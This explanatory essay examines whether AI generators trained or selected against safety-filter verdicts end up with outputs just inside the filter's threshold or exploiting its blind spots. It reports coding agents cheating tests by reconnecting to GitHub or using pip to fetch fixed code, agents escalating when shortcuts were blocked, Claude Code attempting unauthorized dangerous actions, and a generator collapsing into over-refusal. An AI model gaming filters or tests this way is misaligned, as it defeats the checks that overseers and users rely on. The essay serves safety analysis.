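# Generators trained on safety-filter feedback: do their outputs gather at the edge of what passes?

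## How a generator, a safety filter and training feedback fit together

Many AI systems combine a generator with a safety filter. The generator proposes something, such as a paragraph of text, a shell command or a robot's next movement, and the filter passes it, blocks it or replaces it. The generator can be a language model, a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) or a planner that searches for a good route. This separation lets developers keep the generator broadly capable and update the filter whenever their rules change.

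Developers often use the filter's verdicts to train the generator or to select among its outputs. Both practices favour whatever the filter lets through. They are meant to make outputs safer, but they might instead produce outputs that only just pass, or that pass because of the filter's errors. This pressure comes from the system's own training or search, whereas in a jailbreak an outside user deliberately tries to get something past the safeguards.

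### One request through the filter

In a chatbot with a safety filter, the language model writes a candidate answer to the user's prompt. The filter, usually a smaller model, then gives the candidate a score t, which estimates how unsafe it is. If t is below a threshold τ, the user sees the candidate. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes the set-up this way and calls it filtered generation. The distance between t and τ is the output's margin.

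Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, includes an example in which a developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter scores the answer from 0 to 1 in each of four categories. Hate speech, dangerous content and sexual content score practically zero, while harassment scores 0.72, which Google labels medium. The developer has chosen to block harassment from the low band upwards, so the program receives an empty response with "SAFETY" as the reason. If the developer had chosen to block only the high band, the program would have received the answer.

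Developers choose τ in different ways. Google lets the customer set it. *PGuard* (2026), a filter for models that handle images as well as text, calibrates its thresholds on a validation set of examples kept out of the training data. By default, Microsoft blocks any prompt or answer that its classifiers rate medium or high on a four-level severity scale (*Configure content filters*).

Filters of this kind are now common. Anthropic states on its help pages that classifiers run on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and that a weaker model may answer the requests they block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports a filter that refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

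Some filters check actions instead of text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Before the agent runs a command that could do real damage, a second model reviews the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow the command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026.

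### Misses and false alarms

A filter only estimates safety, so it can go wrong in two directions. A miss is an unsafe output that the filter passes. A false alarm is a safe output that it blocks. Anthropic measured both for the Claude Code filter, using 10,000 ordinary commands from its own employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorized. Its percentages work out to roughly these counts:

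| | Filter passes | Filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions (10,000) | 9,960 | 40 false alarms |
| Dangerous actions (52) | 9 misses | 43 |

Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. The Claude Code filter works in two stages. The first stage errs towards blocking, and on its own it missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage, which looks more carefully at whatever the first flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Moving τ up or down involves a similar trade-off.

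The miss rates in the table also depend on which outputs the filter is given. The same two-stage filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on the real overeager actions. In a later test with one dangerous command inserted into each of 1,053 coding sessions, Anthropic found that the filter blocked 937 of the commands and missed 11%. Training the generator changes what it proposes, so a filter that looked fine on the base model's outputs could do much worse on the trained model's outputs, even if the filter itself doesn't change.

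The misses also follow a pattern. In most of those Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but then mistook something the user said for consent. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the filter treats the request as permission to overwrite the change's history. Errors like this matter more here than scattered ones because training can pick up a pattern.

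### How the verdict can reach the generator

A safety filter's decisions don't always feed into the generator's training. When a Gemini filter blocks a response, it deletes the content and, according to Google, "does not provide any feedback to the model." Without feedback, the filter doesn't move the generator's outputs towards its threshold or away from it.

The lightest form of feedback is selection, in which the system draws several candidates and releases one that passes, or asks for another try. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of filters for models that take images and text, the filter checks a saved candidate, and the system then publishes it, requests one revision or substitutes a fixed message. Claude Code goes further by telling the agent why an action was denied and letting it keep trying until it collects three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also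 instructs the agent to "find a safer path, don't try to route around the block", which is a reasonable precaution because the nearest unblocked alternative to a forbidden action is often nearly the same action. None of this changes the generator's parameters, but the final output still results from a search for something that passes.

The heavier forms mostly change the generator itself, through reinforcement learning. The generator produces outputs, a reward function gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. The generator as it stood before this training is the base policy. Developers usually want to stay fairly close to it, so they subtract a penalty for moving away. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

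E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward, π the generator in training and π_ref a reference model, typically the base policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this case, it is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained generator and its probability under the base policy, averaged over the trained generator's outputs. If the base policy gave some answer one time in a hundred and the trained generator always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, about 4.6. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy and so increases the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training favours high-reward outputs over what the generator would have produced anyway. The penalty doesn't depend on why an output scores well, so a real improvement and an exploited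 mistake in the filter receive the same penalty if the base policy produced them equally often.

The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when training shifts probability towards outputs that score highly on the stand-in but do worse on the real objective. If the reward is the filter's verdict, every unsafe output the filter misses receives the full reward.

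The simplest such reward is pass/fail. Alibaba's Qwen team used one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of released filters. Their generator received a reward of 1 if the filter labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise, so an answer that barely passed received the same reward as one that passed easily.

A graded reward makes finer distinctions, though developers grade different things. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) penalizes unsafe outputs in proportion to the severity of the harm and also rewards helpfulness. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) varies the reward with the kind of prompt. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5. For a merely sensitive prompt, safety earns up to 0.5 and answering the question earns another 1.0. A developer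 could also use the filter's score t directly, and the reward would then keep rising as t fell further below τ.

For agents that act in a physical or simulated world, the filter often replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A filter that does this is called a shield. The developer can then reduce the agent's reward each time the shield overrides an action.

Finally, a filter that is itself a neural network can pass back gradients, which show how fast and in which direction the score would change with each small change in the input. Ball and Haupt cite an earlier method, Plug and Play Language Models, that uses gradients or raw scores from a small classifier to steer text as the model writes it. Passing back gradients reveals more detail about the filter than any other route, including detail about its mistakes.

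### Where the outputs can end up

Feedback from a filter can push outputs towards four quite different places:

- comfortably safe answers, harmless in fact and with scores well below τ
- answers just inside the threshold, which a slightly stricter filter would block
- answers that pass but are unsafe in fact
- refusals, which pass because they contain almost nothing

The Qwen experiment is an example of the last of these. Before training, the generator refused 12.9% of the test prompts when answering without written reasoning. After training on the pass/fail reward alone, it refused 96.6%, and WildGuard, a filter not used in the reward, rated every answer safe. The training prompts were all harmful requests, so refusing was rarely a mistake during training. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the trained model must have refused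 at least about 135 of the harmless requests.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes a fix, which replaced the pass/fail reward with a helpfulness score capped at −5 for a refusal and at −10 for an unsafe answer. Refusals dropped to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of answers safe. A larger language model acting as judge rated only 86.5% safe. That gap is weak evidence that training produced unsafe answers that satisfy filters, because the larger judge also rated fewer of the untrained model's answers safe (47.5% against WildGuard's 64.7%).

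Someone who looks only at filter scores can easily mistake refusals for answers that are well within the safe range. Ball and Haupt encountered this problem when they used a reward based only on distance from the threshold τ. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, converged on refusing nearly everything. Its scores were safely far from τ, but its helpfulness rating on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

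In the same paper, Ball and Haupt make the most explicit claim about outputs just inside the threshold, but they give rather little direct evidence for it. They write that training a generator to avoid the filter often pushes its outputs towards the decision boundary, where the filter is least reliable. Their main experiments compare models trained to stay away from the boundary with the original base models. That comparison doesn't include a generator trained simply to avoid being blocked, so they assumed the crowding and did not measure it.

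In their data, relatively few of the base models' answers scored near the threshold (τ = 0.5), at least on the filter's probability scale. Between 80% and 93% of answers to jailbreak prompts, and at least 99% of answers to harmless prompts, already had scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. This may partly reflect an overconfident filter, since a classifier's probabilities can bunch up near 0 and 1 even when the cases are hard.

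Unsafe answers that pass the filter can be far from the threshold τ. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that a filter may be confidently wrong about some types of harm, in which case rewarding distance from τ could produce more such answers.

### Two different edges

"The edge" can mean either the filter's threshold or the true boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. The filter only approximates that boundary, and its developers sometimes deliberately set the threshold away from it.

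Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a buffer of content it considered very likely benign. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to distinguish harmless uses in more detail, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker fallback model. The update moved the filter's boundary, but questions about interpreting lab results were just as harmless before it. A generator whose outputs clustered at the original boundary would still have been far from anything dangerous, so the clustering would have mattered little. Clustering at the updated boundary would leave less room for error.

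The Claude Code misses are errors in the opposite direction, where the filter allows actions it should block. In those cases, an agent could stay well within the filter's limit and still delete something it shouldn't.

People can disagree about where the true boundary lies. The Qwen team found that existing filters and test sets follow different safety policies, and they added a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Counting that content as unsafe matched the human labels better than counting it as safe on one benchmark but worse on another. Anyone claiming that outputs have gathered at the true boundary therefore has to specify whose policy defines what is unsafe.

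## Why training to pass can leave outputs just inside the threshold

If developers block the output a system would otherwise choose, the system may switch to something almost identical. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, makes this argument about an AI whose programmers keep adding penalties to its goal. If the programmers penalize the action that the goal ranks highest, the next-best action may be the one most like it that doesn't trigger the penalty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015).

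### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and the best remaining plan is cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedules, and the AI plans to research a new one. Under broader penalties, it plans to build a machine that administers the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each new plan is roughly the smallest change that escapes the latest penalty.

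The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for something, so that whatever made the forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. Second, the options must be too many and too varied for anyone to check all the similar ones. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can confirm that no other square is nearly equivalent to it. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess fails this condition even though it is complicated, because its rules define winning exactly and nobody has to keep correcting a chess program's definition of a win.

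A generator trained against a safety filter can meet all of these conditions. Reinforcement learning is a search, the space of possible paragraphs or shell commands is enormous, and the filter only approximates the true boundary. Something besides the filter must also favour the blocked output. This could be a reward for helpfulness or for finishing a task, or it could be the KL penalty, which favours whatever the base policy tended to produce. The reward and the KL penalty have rather different effects.

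The Arbital entry concludes that AIs should choose from approved categories of action rather than from everything not yet forbidden. In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano accepts the logic but doubts that it will matter much. Christiano thinks that maximizing a goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed", and so expects reasonable people to work on other designs. That expectation hasn't held up well for filters, since developers now combine a reward with a penalty for failing a safety check. Christiano also argues more broadly that prohibitions are just one kind of crude stand-in for human values, and that the other kinds aren't promising either.

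A learned filter is less brittle than a list of prohibitions, and Stuart Armstrong suggested learning as a way out of the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one next, and the list of forbidden colours grows. Armstrong would prefer the robot to treat the prohibitions as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. More ambitiously, it might learn from rules about cats, paintings and drunk owners that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether this could work without the robot learning to manipulate the person who sets the rules. A later comment, apparently by Armstrong, disowns the post without giving reasons.

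One reader of the post argued that neural networks tend to learn smooth, simple rules, so they should rarely learn a loophole as contrived as "any vase but a white one". Another answered that the bad rule is sometimes the simpler one. Both points seem right for safety filters. A decent classifier will generalize from white vases to blue ones, which closes the obvious loopholes, but it will still make errors that nobody chose or anticipated. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the same problem within a single AI that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it searches widely enough for ways to make money, it will find some that it considers honest and we wouldn't.

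### What happened when developers closed a shortcut

A commenter on Armstrong's post recalls an old, real case of this. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could swap places with the fuel tenders at the rear. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took time. A new loophole then favoured ships that sank themselves when damaged, so they no longer slowed the fleet.

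Coding agents are a more recent example. In a common training task, an agent receives a bug report and a copy of the software, and earns a reward if its repair passes the tests. The real repair is often public, so finding it can be easier than working it out. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team removed links and labels in the local copy that could lead agents to the later repair. As training went on, agents tried to reconnect the copy to GitHub, download the project again or fetch its history with other tools. The team then blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent what was prohibited. After inspecting the agents' work by hand, the team reported that the cheating was "effectively eliminated".

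Other developers found routes that Qwen's rule, as described, would miss. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that used the package installer pip to get a newer release of the software and then read its source code. That command contains no repository link. The same report mentions many exploit paths that its developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) lists four shortcuts, including Git history and pip, and closes them by disabling Git and allowing network connections only to named services. This is close to Arbital's advice about approved categories, but it also removes the general web access that the Qwen team thought agents needed to install packages and read documentation.

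These cases fit the argument fairly well, but they can't show crowding at a threshold because the blocks were rules without a score. The new shortcuts were close to the old ones only in that they did the same job. The Qwen team also links the new shortcuts to the agent's growing capability, so some of them might have appeared without the block. The next-best option isn't always close to the blocked one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes agents that turned to much more drastic methods when easier ways of cheating were blocked.

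### The smallest change that passes

Simple models can make the argument exact, though they are only illustrations, and their numbers come from arithmetic, not experiments. We can treat the filter score t as the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) that an output is unsafe. A threshold of τ = 0 then corresponds to a probability of one half, and scores have no upper or lower limit.

Many policies would make a generator's outputs always pass the filter, including one that only repeats a single harmless sentence. Of these, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) looks for the one closest to the base policy, as measured by KL divergence. That policy is the base policy conditioned on passing, which removes every output the filter would block and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one.

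The proof takes one line. Let p0 be the base policy, A the share of its outputs that pass, and p* the conditioned policy. For any policy q whose outputs always pass,

KL(q ‖ p0) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln A

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first term on the right is zero only when q equals p*, so the smallest possible value of the left side is −ln A. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty, the ideal policy approaches p* as the weight β shrinks towards zero.

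The outputs' scores after training depend on the base policy's scores. The table below assumes that the base policy's scores on a given prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score before | Share that passes before | Average distance below τ after conditioning | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.23 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.7 |
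| −2 | 97.7% | 2.06 | 0.02 |

When the base policy's average score is 2, only 1.7% of its outputs lie within half a unit below the threshold. After conditioning on passing, 73% do. A typical output then passes narrowly, at 0.37 below the threshold, where the filter assigns a probability of about 0.41 that it is unsafe. When the average is −2, conditioning changes almost nothing. If training changes the base policy as little as possible, outputs should therefore crowd near the threshold on prompts where the base policy usually fails, but not on ordinary prompts.

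Conditioning on a pass makes answers near the threshold more common by removing the ones that fail, without moving any passing answer towards the threshold. If one passing answer was twice as likely as another before, it still is afterwards. Someone who kept asking the original generator until an answer passed would get exactly the same distribution.

The passing outputs also keep their original proportions before β reaches zero, when some outputs still fail. Dymetman gives a formula for the β at which a chosen share of outputs will pass, if passing is worth 1. For 90% to pass, β must be about 0.45 if half of the base policy's outputs already pass, and about 0.17 if only 2.3% do.

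Measuring least change by distance instead of probability puts outputs much closer to the threshold. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who can, with some effort, alter their own features to get a better decision from a classifier. People the classifier already accepts change nothing, while those it rejects make the smallest change that gets them accepted, if acceptance is worth the effort, and so land on the boundary. *CGCE* (2025), a safeguard for image and video generators, does something similar to prompts. If its classifier detects a forbidden concept, the system adjusts the prompt's numerical representation step by step to lower the score, stopping when the score falls below 0.5 or the steps run out. A prompt that passes this way ends up below 0.5 by no more than the amount the last step lowered its score.

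Real training may not reach the conditioned policy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and Dymetman argues that memorizing a few passing outputs can be much easier for it than producing all of them in the right proportions. In a toy experiment, a small model produced three-token sequences that passed if the first token matched the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences passed. The model chose each token based only on the one before, so it couldn't reproduce the conditioned policy. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Such collapse could leave outputs anywhere in the passing region, depending on what is easiest to learn.

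The Qwen3Guard experiment, in which the generator ended up refusing almost everything, looks more like collapse than least change. WildGuard's ratings and the initial refusal rate imply that at least 52% of the untrained model's answers were safe and not refusals. Keeping only the answers that pass can only raise that share. After training, only 3.4% of answers were not refusals, whereas least change predicts most would be if Qwen3Guard's verdicts roughly matched WildGuard's, and at least 35% even under the larger judge's stricter ratings.

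### A second goal that pulls towards the threshold

The calculation so far leaves out any reason to prefer one passing output over another. Adding one requires the general solution to the training objective E[r] − β · KL, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability π(y) of each output y, and set the result to zero:

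r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / p0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that output's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

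Now suppose that utility rises with the filter score at a slope a, and that blocked outputs earn too little to matter. This might happen with a question about toxic chemicals, where a more specific answer is more useful and also looks more dangerous to the filter. Below the threshold, the density of scores after training is proportional to

p0(t) · exp(a t / β)

Where p0 is roughly flat, the density rises exponentially up to the threshold and then drops to zero. The average gap between an output and the threshold is β/a, which is 0.2 when β = 0.1 and a = 0.5. Halving β strengthens the optimization pressure and halves the gap.

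In this model, training moves outputs towards the threshold. When the base policy's average score is −2, its passing outputs sit about 2.06 below the threshold on average. The exponential factor raises the average of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 by a/β. If a/β is 4, the average becomes 2 before the filter cuts off the top, and the passing outputs then average 0.37 below the threshold. This is the same distribution that conditioning produced on the much harder prompt.

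If a is zero, this pull disappears and the solution is just least change. If the filter tends to rate useful answers as safer, a is negative and training moves outputs away from the threshold. The slope a can differ from prompt to prompt. It is probably negligible for a pasta recipe request. The worrying cases are prompts where detail or boldness makes an output more useful but also makes the filter rate it as less safe. The helpfulness reward that the Qwen team adopted to reduce refusals could create a positive slope on sensitive prompts.

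Ball and Haupt expect crowding when developers train a generator to reduce the chance of being filtered. In these models, however, that objective leads to crowding only if the base policy usually fails on the prompt or there is a second goal that rises with the score. Ball and Haupt also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system's utility is lowest at the threshold, but this result concerns the harm from crowding rather than its cause.

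### How randomness sets the margin

A generator rarely controls its score exactly. Suppose it can aim for a score d below the threshold, but its actual scores scatter around that target with a spread of s. Passing earns a reward R. Utility still rises with the score at slope a, and this time the generator receives it whatever the verdict. Leaving out the KL penalty, the expected payoff is

R · Φ(d/s) − a · d

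where Φ(d/s) is the probability that a normally distributed score falls below the threshold. A larger gap makes passing more likely but gives up utility. The best gap balances the two:

(R/s) · φ(d/s) = a

Here φ is the normal bell curve. The equation usually has two solutions, one on each side of the threshold. The larger is the best gap and the smaller is a local worst. (With utility that rises forever, a generator could also ignore the filter, but for the numbers below it would need scores more than 17 units above the threshold to do as well.) For a/R = 0.05:

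| Spread of scores, s | Best gap, d | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 97.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.99% |

A generator whose filter scores vary less can have an average score closer to the threshold and still pass more often. This could mislead a developer who watches only the pass rate, since the rate rises as the margin shrinks. Training may itself reduce this spread. In Dymetman's toy experiment, the model's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 as β decreased. Variety in wording isn't the same as spread in filter scores, so this is only a reason to suspect that margins would shrink during training.

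The economics paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyzes nearly the same problem. It considers a company that benefits from imposing some risk on others, such as a railroad whose sparks can set fire to fields, but doesn't know exactly where a court will set the legal limit. When the fine is a constant K, the company's best choice of risk level x satisfies B′(x) = K · F′(x), where B(x) is the benefit from that risk level and F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below x. Replacing B′ with a, K with R and F′ with φ(d/s)/s gives the equation above. The mathematics is the same whether the uncertainty lies in the output or in the limit.

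Calfee and Craswell find that when the limit is known and set at the socially best level, a company paying damages for violations meets it exactly. Under uncertainty, the company may do more or less than the limit requires. In the filter model, uncertainty can likewise widen or narrow the best gap. With a/R = 0.05, the gap grows with s until s reaches about 4.8, then shrinks. Above about 8, the equation has no solution because the generator has too little control over passing for giving up utility to be worthwhile.

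Some evidence suggests that companies leave margins of this kind. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006) examined monthly water pollution records from plants across the United States from 1991 to 1999. Plants with more variable discharges had lower median discharges, as one would expect if managers left extra room for bad months. Managers can plan for bad months deliberately, but a generator would have to learn its margin from rewards, so the comparison is better evidence for the logic than for any prediction about language models.

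### A reward that keeps rising past the threshold

A graded reward keeps pushing scores down after an output passes. If the reward is −k · t, where t is the score, the exponential factor becomes exp(−k t / β), which favours lower scores on both sides of the threshold. If utility also rises with the score at slope a, training still pushes passing outputs away from the threshold whenever k is larger than a.

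For the prompt on which the base policy averages 2, training with k/β = 4 and no competing goal moves the average to −2. The typical output is now two units inside the threshold, although 2.3% of outputs still fail. The KL divergence from the base policy is 8, about twice the divergence under conditioning, because training moved the generator much further than it needed to pass.

The lowest scores may not belong to the safest outputs, so this apparent solution to the crowding problem can favor unsafe ones. Suppose ordinary safe answers all score −2, but one output in a million uses an odd format that the filter misreads, so that it is unsafe but scores −10. At that score, the filter's estimated chance of harm is less than one in 20,000. The graded reward multiplies the odds of the misread outputs by exp(8k/β). With k/β = 1, they rise to 0.3% of all outputs. With k/β = 1.5 they reach 14%,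 and with k/β = 2 they reach 90%. Under a pass/fail reward they would stay at about one in a million, because the safe answers would get the same reward.

The result depends heavily on the scale of the reward. If the developer rewards low probability instead of low log-odds, the two kinds of output differ by only 0.12, and k/β would have to be about 134 to produce the same 90%. A reward that levels off increases much less for an extreme error.

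Dymetman notes that when a single output has the highest reward, maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on it. That output could be a harmless refusal or something the filter has seriously misjudged. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases like the second, in which optimizers exploited bugs in physics simulators and blind spots in learned models. Checking only the outputs near the threshold would miss an error like the one at −10, because the filter rates it among the safest outputs.

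### Why a costly limit is met exactly

Engineers often treat safety as a limit instead of adding it to the reward. They maximize utility U(t) subject to the condition that t is no higher than τ. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, set out the standard method, which combines the objective and the limits in one expression, the Lagrangian. For a single limit on something to be maximized, it is

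U(t) − λ (t − τ)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on each unit of score. (The λ in the derivation of the exponential formula was one too, for the condition that probabilities add to one.) For an inequality limit the price can't be negative, and the solution must also satisfy

λ (t − τ) = 0

This condition is complementary slackness. Either the price is zero, or the score is exactly at the limit.

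For example, let utility be U(t) = −(t − 3)²/2, which peaks at a score of t = 3, and let the limit be 0. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives t = 3 − λ, where λ is the multiplier on the limit. If λ were 0, the score would be 3, over the limit. So λ must be positive, and complementary slackness then puts the score at the limit, t = 0, which gives λ = 3. This is the rate at which utility rises as the limit is raised, so raising the limit by 0.1 would add about 0.3 to utility. If utility peaked at −1 instead, λ would be 0 and the score would stay at −1.

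When a limit reduces the reward a generator can earn, the best solution therefore tends to lie at that limit. As the spread of scores shrinks to zero, the pass/fail model approaches the same result. Likewise, a planner looking for the shortest path around an obstacle tends to choose one that touches it. But the score lands exactly on the limit only if the penalty has the right weight. If a developer sets the weight by hand in the example, a weight of 2 leaves the score one unit over the limit and a weight of 4 leaves it one unit inside.

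The conclusion also depends on good options existing right up to the limit. Utility might have a second peak well inside the safe region, higher than anything at the edge, and the best permitted choice would then be far from the limit. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument has the same gap, because the best alternative to a forbidden action may not resemble it.

Some methods for training language models limit the average harm score over many outputs instead of the score of each one. Complementary slackness then applies to the average. If half of the outputs score one unit below the limit and half score one unit above it, the average equals the limit even though no output is near it.

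## Choosing the best of many candidates that pass

A system can put selection pressure on its outputs without training the generator by drawing several candidates for the same prompt, discarding those the filter blocks and releasing one of the rest. If it releases the first candidate that passes, its outputs follow the base policy's distribution, only conditioned on passing. If it collects many passing candidates and releases the one with the highest rating, it searches through outputs the filter should have blocked as well as good answers.

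### Releasing the first candidate that passes

Suppose 5% of the candidates for some prompt are unsafe, and the filter misses 2% of the unsafe ones and blocks 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 5,000 are unsafe and 100 of those pass. Of the 95,000 safe candidates, 94,050 pass. A user who receives the first passing candidate therefore has a 100 in 94,150 chance (0.106%) of getting an unsafe one, whether the system found it on the first try or the fortieth.

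Most studies of sampling many candidates assume an accurate verifier, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, and real ones rarely are. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for verifiers that make mistakes, and tests it on maths, science and coding problems. Let s be the share of candidates that pass and a the share that pass and are also good. If the system draws N candidates and releases a random passing one, the chance that it releases a good one is

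(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Choosing at random among the passing candidates gives the same chance of success as taking the first. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the chance of success levels off at a/s, the share of passing candidates that are good. Extra candidates make it less likely that the user gets nothing, but they can't raise the chance of success above a/s.

The ceiling can be low on prompts where most candidates are unsafe. If 95% of the candidates were unsafe and the filter's error rates stayed the same, 28% of the passing candidates would be unsafe. With the same generator and filter, a system that gave up after one block would release an unsafe answer 1.9% of the time, while one that retried until something passed would do so 28% of the time. This seems a good reason to limit retries, as Claude Code does. Adding more filters may help less than hoped, because their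 mistakes overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one maths benchmark passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply the first-pass rule to every token. A small network reads the language model's internal state and estimates a "value", the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The system draws several possible next tokens and keeps the first whose value is at least c. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the highest value. Apart from that fallback, each token is a sample from the base policy conditioned on a value of at least c.

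This rule doesn't favor tokens with values far above c over those that barely pass, so an error in a token's value changes the policy only if it moves that value across c. A small error can do that only when the value is already near c. The main alternative, controlled decoding, multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in its value, much like the graded rewards in the last section, so every error has some effect. When many tokens have values close to c, the first-pass rule has less of an advantage and can do worse than controlled decoding.

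Einbinder and colleagues also bound how often the rule interferes with an answer that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt on which the base policy is safe with probability p, the share of safe answers affected is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.9, the bound is 11% for c = 0.5 and 1.2% for c = 0.1. It assumes exact values. When the values are estimated, the researchers set c using a separate collection of safe answers.

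Value-filtered decoding raised the share of harmless answers on three sets of safety prompts from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. Controlled decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. When the researchers added noise to the estimated values, value-filtered decoding did better in all but one comparison. However, the same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training the small network and judged the final answers. Both the labels and the judgments would therefore miss any kind of harm that Llama overlooks, so the results are of little use for estimating how many harmful answers got through undetected.

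### Releasing the highest-rated candidate that passes

Suppose a scoring model rates each passing candidate for usefulness and the system releases the highest-rated one. This is best-of-n applied after a filter. If unsafe candidates always rate higher than safe ones, the system releases an unsafe candidate whenever at least one is among the n that pass. In the first example above, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.00106)^n, which is about 10% for 100 passing candidates and 65% for 1,000, even though the filter still misses only 2% of unsafe candidates.

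If usefulness and harm are unrelated, every passing candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and the chance stays at 0.106% for any n. The table also shows two cases in between, which assume that the ratings of safe and unsafe candidates are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Ratings of unsafe candidates | Winner unsafe, 100 passing | Winner unsafe, 1,000 passing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as safe ones | 0.1% | 0.1% |
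| One standard deviation higher on average | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Two standard deviations higher on average | 3.4% | 12% |
| Always higher | 10% | 65% |

The danger depends heavily on the scorer and the prompt. If unsafe candidates tend to score lower, a larger n makes the selected candidate safer.

Choosing the most useful passing candidate can also concentrate outputs near the threshold. Consider the base policy from the last section whose filter scores average 2 below τ, and suppose that usefulness rises steadily with the filter score. A single passing candidate lies 2.06 below τ on average. The best of 10 lies 0.68 below, the best of 100 lies 0.14 below, and the best of 1,000 lies 0.02 below. If usefulness is unrelated to the filter score, the average stays at 2.06 below τ regardless of the number of candidates.

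A system could instead release the candidate that the filter rates safest. With 100 candidates, that one would score about 4.5 below τ. Iyengar shows that the success rate then tends towards the share of good candidates among those with the verifier's highest scores, rather than among all that pass. This is no improvement if the verifier gives its best scores to its worst misjudgments, as with the oddly formatted outputs in the last section.

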